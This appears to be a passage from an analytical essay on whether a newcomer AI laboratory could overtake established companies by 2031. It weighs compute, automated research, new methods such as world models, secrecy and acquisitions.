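Self-improvement could help newcomers too, if they can rent the same automated researchers. A team of 50 might then do the work of thousands. But an established laboratory can keep its best system for itself. Parekh reports that OpenAI already has an unreleased model that predicts text better than anything it sells. Running thousands of automated researchers would also take a lot of computing power, which newcomers would have to rent, possibly from the established companies that already have it.

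Automating AI research favours whoever owns the most chips if progress comes mainly from large experiments. If a few good ideas matter more, a small group might still find one first.

### Would a new method favour a newcomer?

The best case for a new company leading in 2031 is that the next important method will make the established companies' advantages less valuable. Radical Ventures lists new laboratories working on world models, learning from experience, models that keep learning after release, and diffusion. A company built around one of these methods has no existing product to protect and can put all its staff on the method. An established laboratory has to divide its chips between the new method and the language models that earn its revenue.

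FutureSearch concedes part of this case. It notes that AMI Labs' world models would hardly show up on an index of text-based tests, so the late date for AMI partly reflects what the index measures. Similarly, an Ineffable Intelligence system that learned from experience without human text might take years to do well on tests designed for language models. If either approach succeeded first in robotics or scientific discovery, its success would be slow to appear in the usual rankings. The company claim, however, requires the newcomer to lead one of those rankings or earn the most revenue by the end of 2031.

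A newcomer might also keep its method secret. OpenAI could use the transformer because Google had published it, whereas Safe Superintelligence publishes nothing. Secrecy could protect a lead for a while, but just knowing that something works helps researchers a great deal. The established companies could also hire people who know the method and test it at a larger scale.

They could also buy the company. Radical Ventures, which invests in several new laboratories, says such laboratories ordinarily end up being bought or having their teams hired, and that reaching the frontier is the optimistic outcome. As an investor, it has little reason to play down their chances. Anthropic can now pay with its shares, which are worth more than a trillion dollars in total, and Google's are worth far more. Regulators may block some purchases, and founders who want independence may refuse to sell. But if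 the inventors of the successor to language models accepted an offer, as DeepMind's founders did in 2014, the leader in 2031 could still be a company that exists today, even if a new company developed the winning method.
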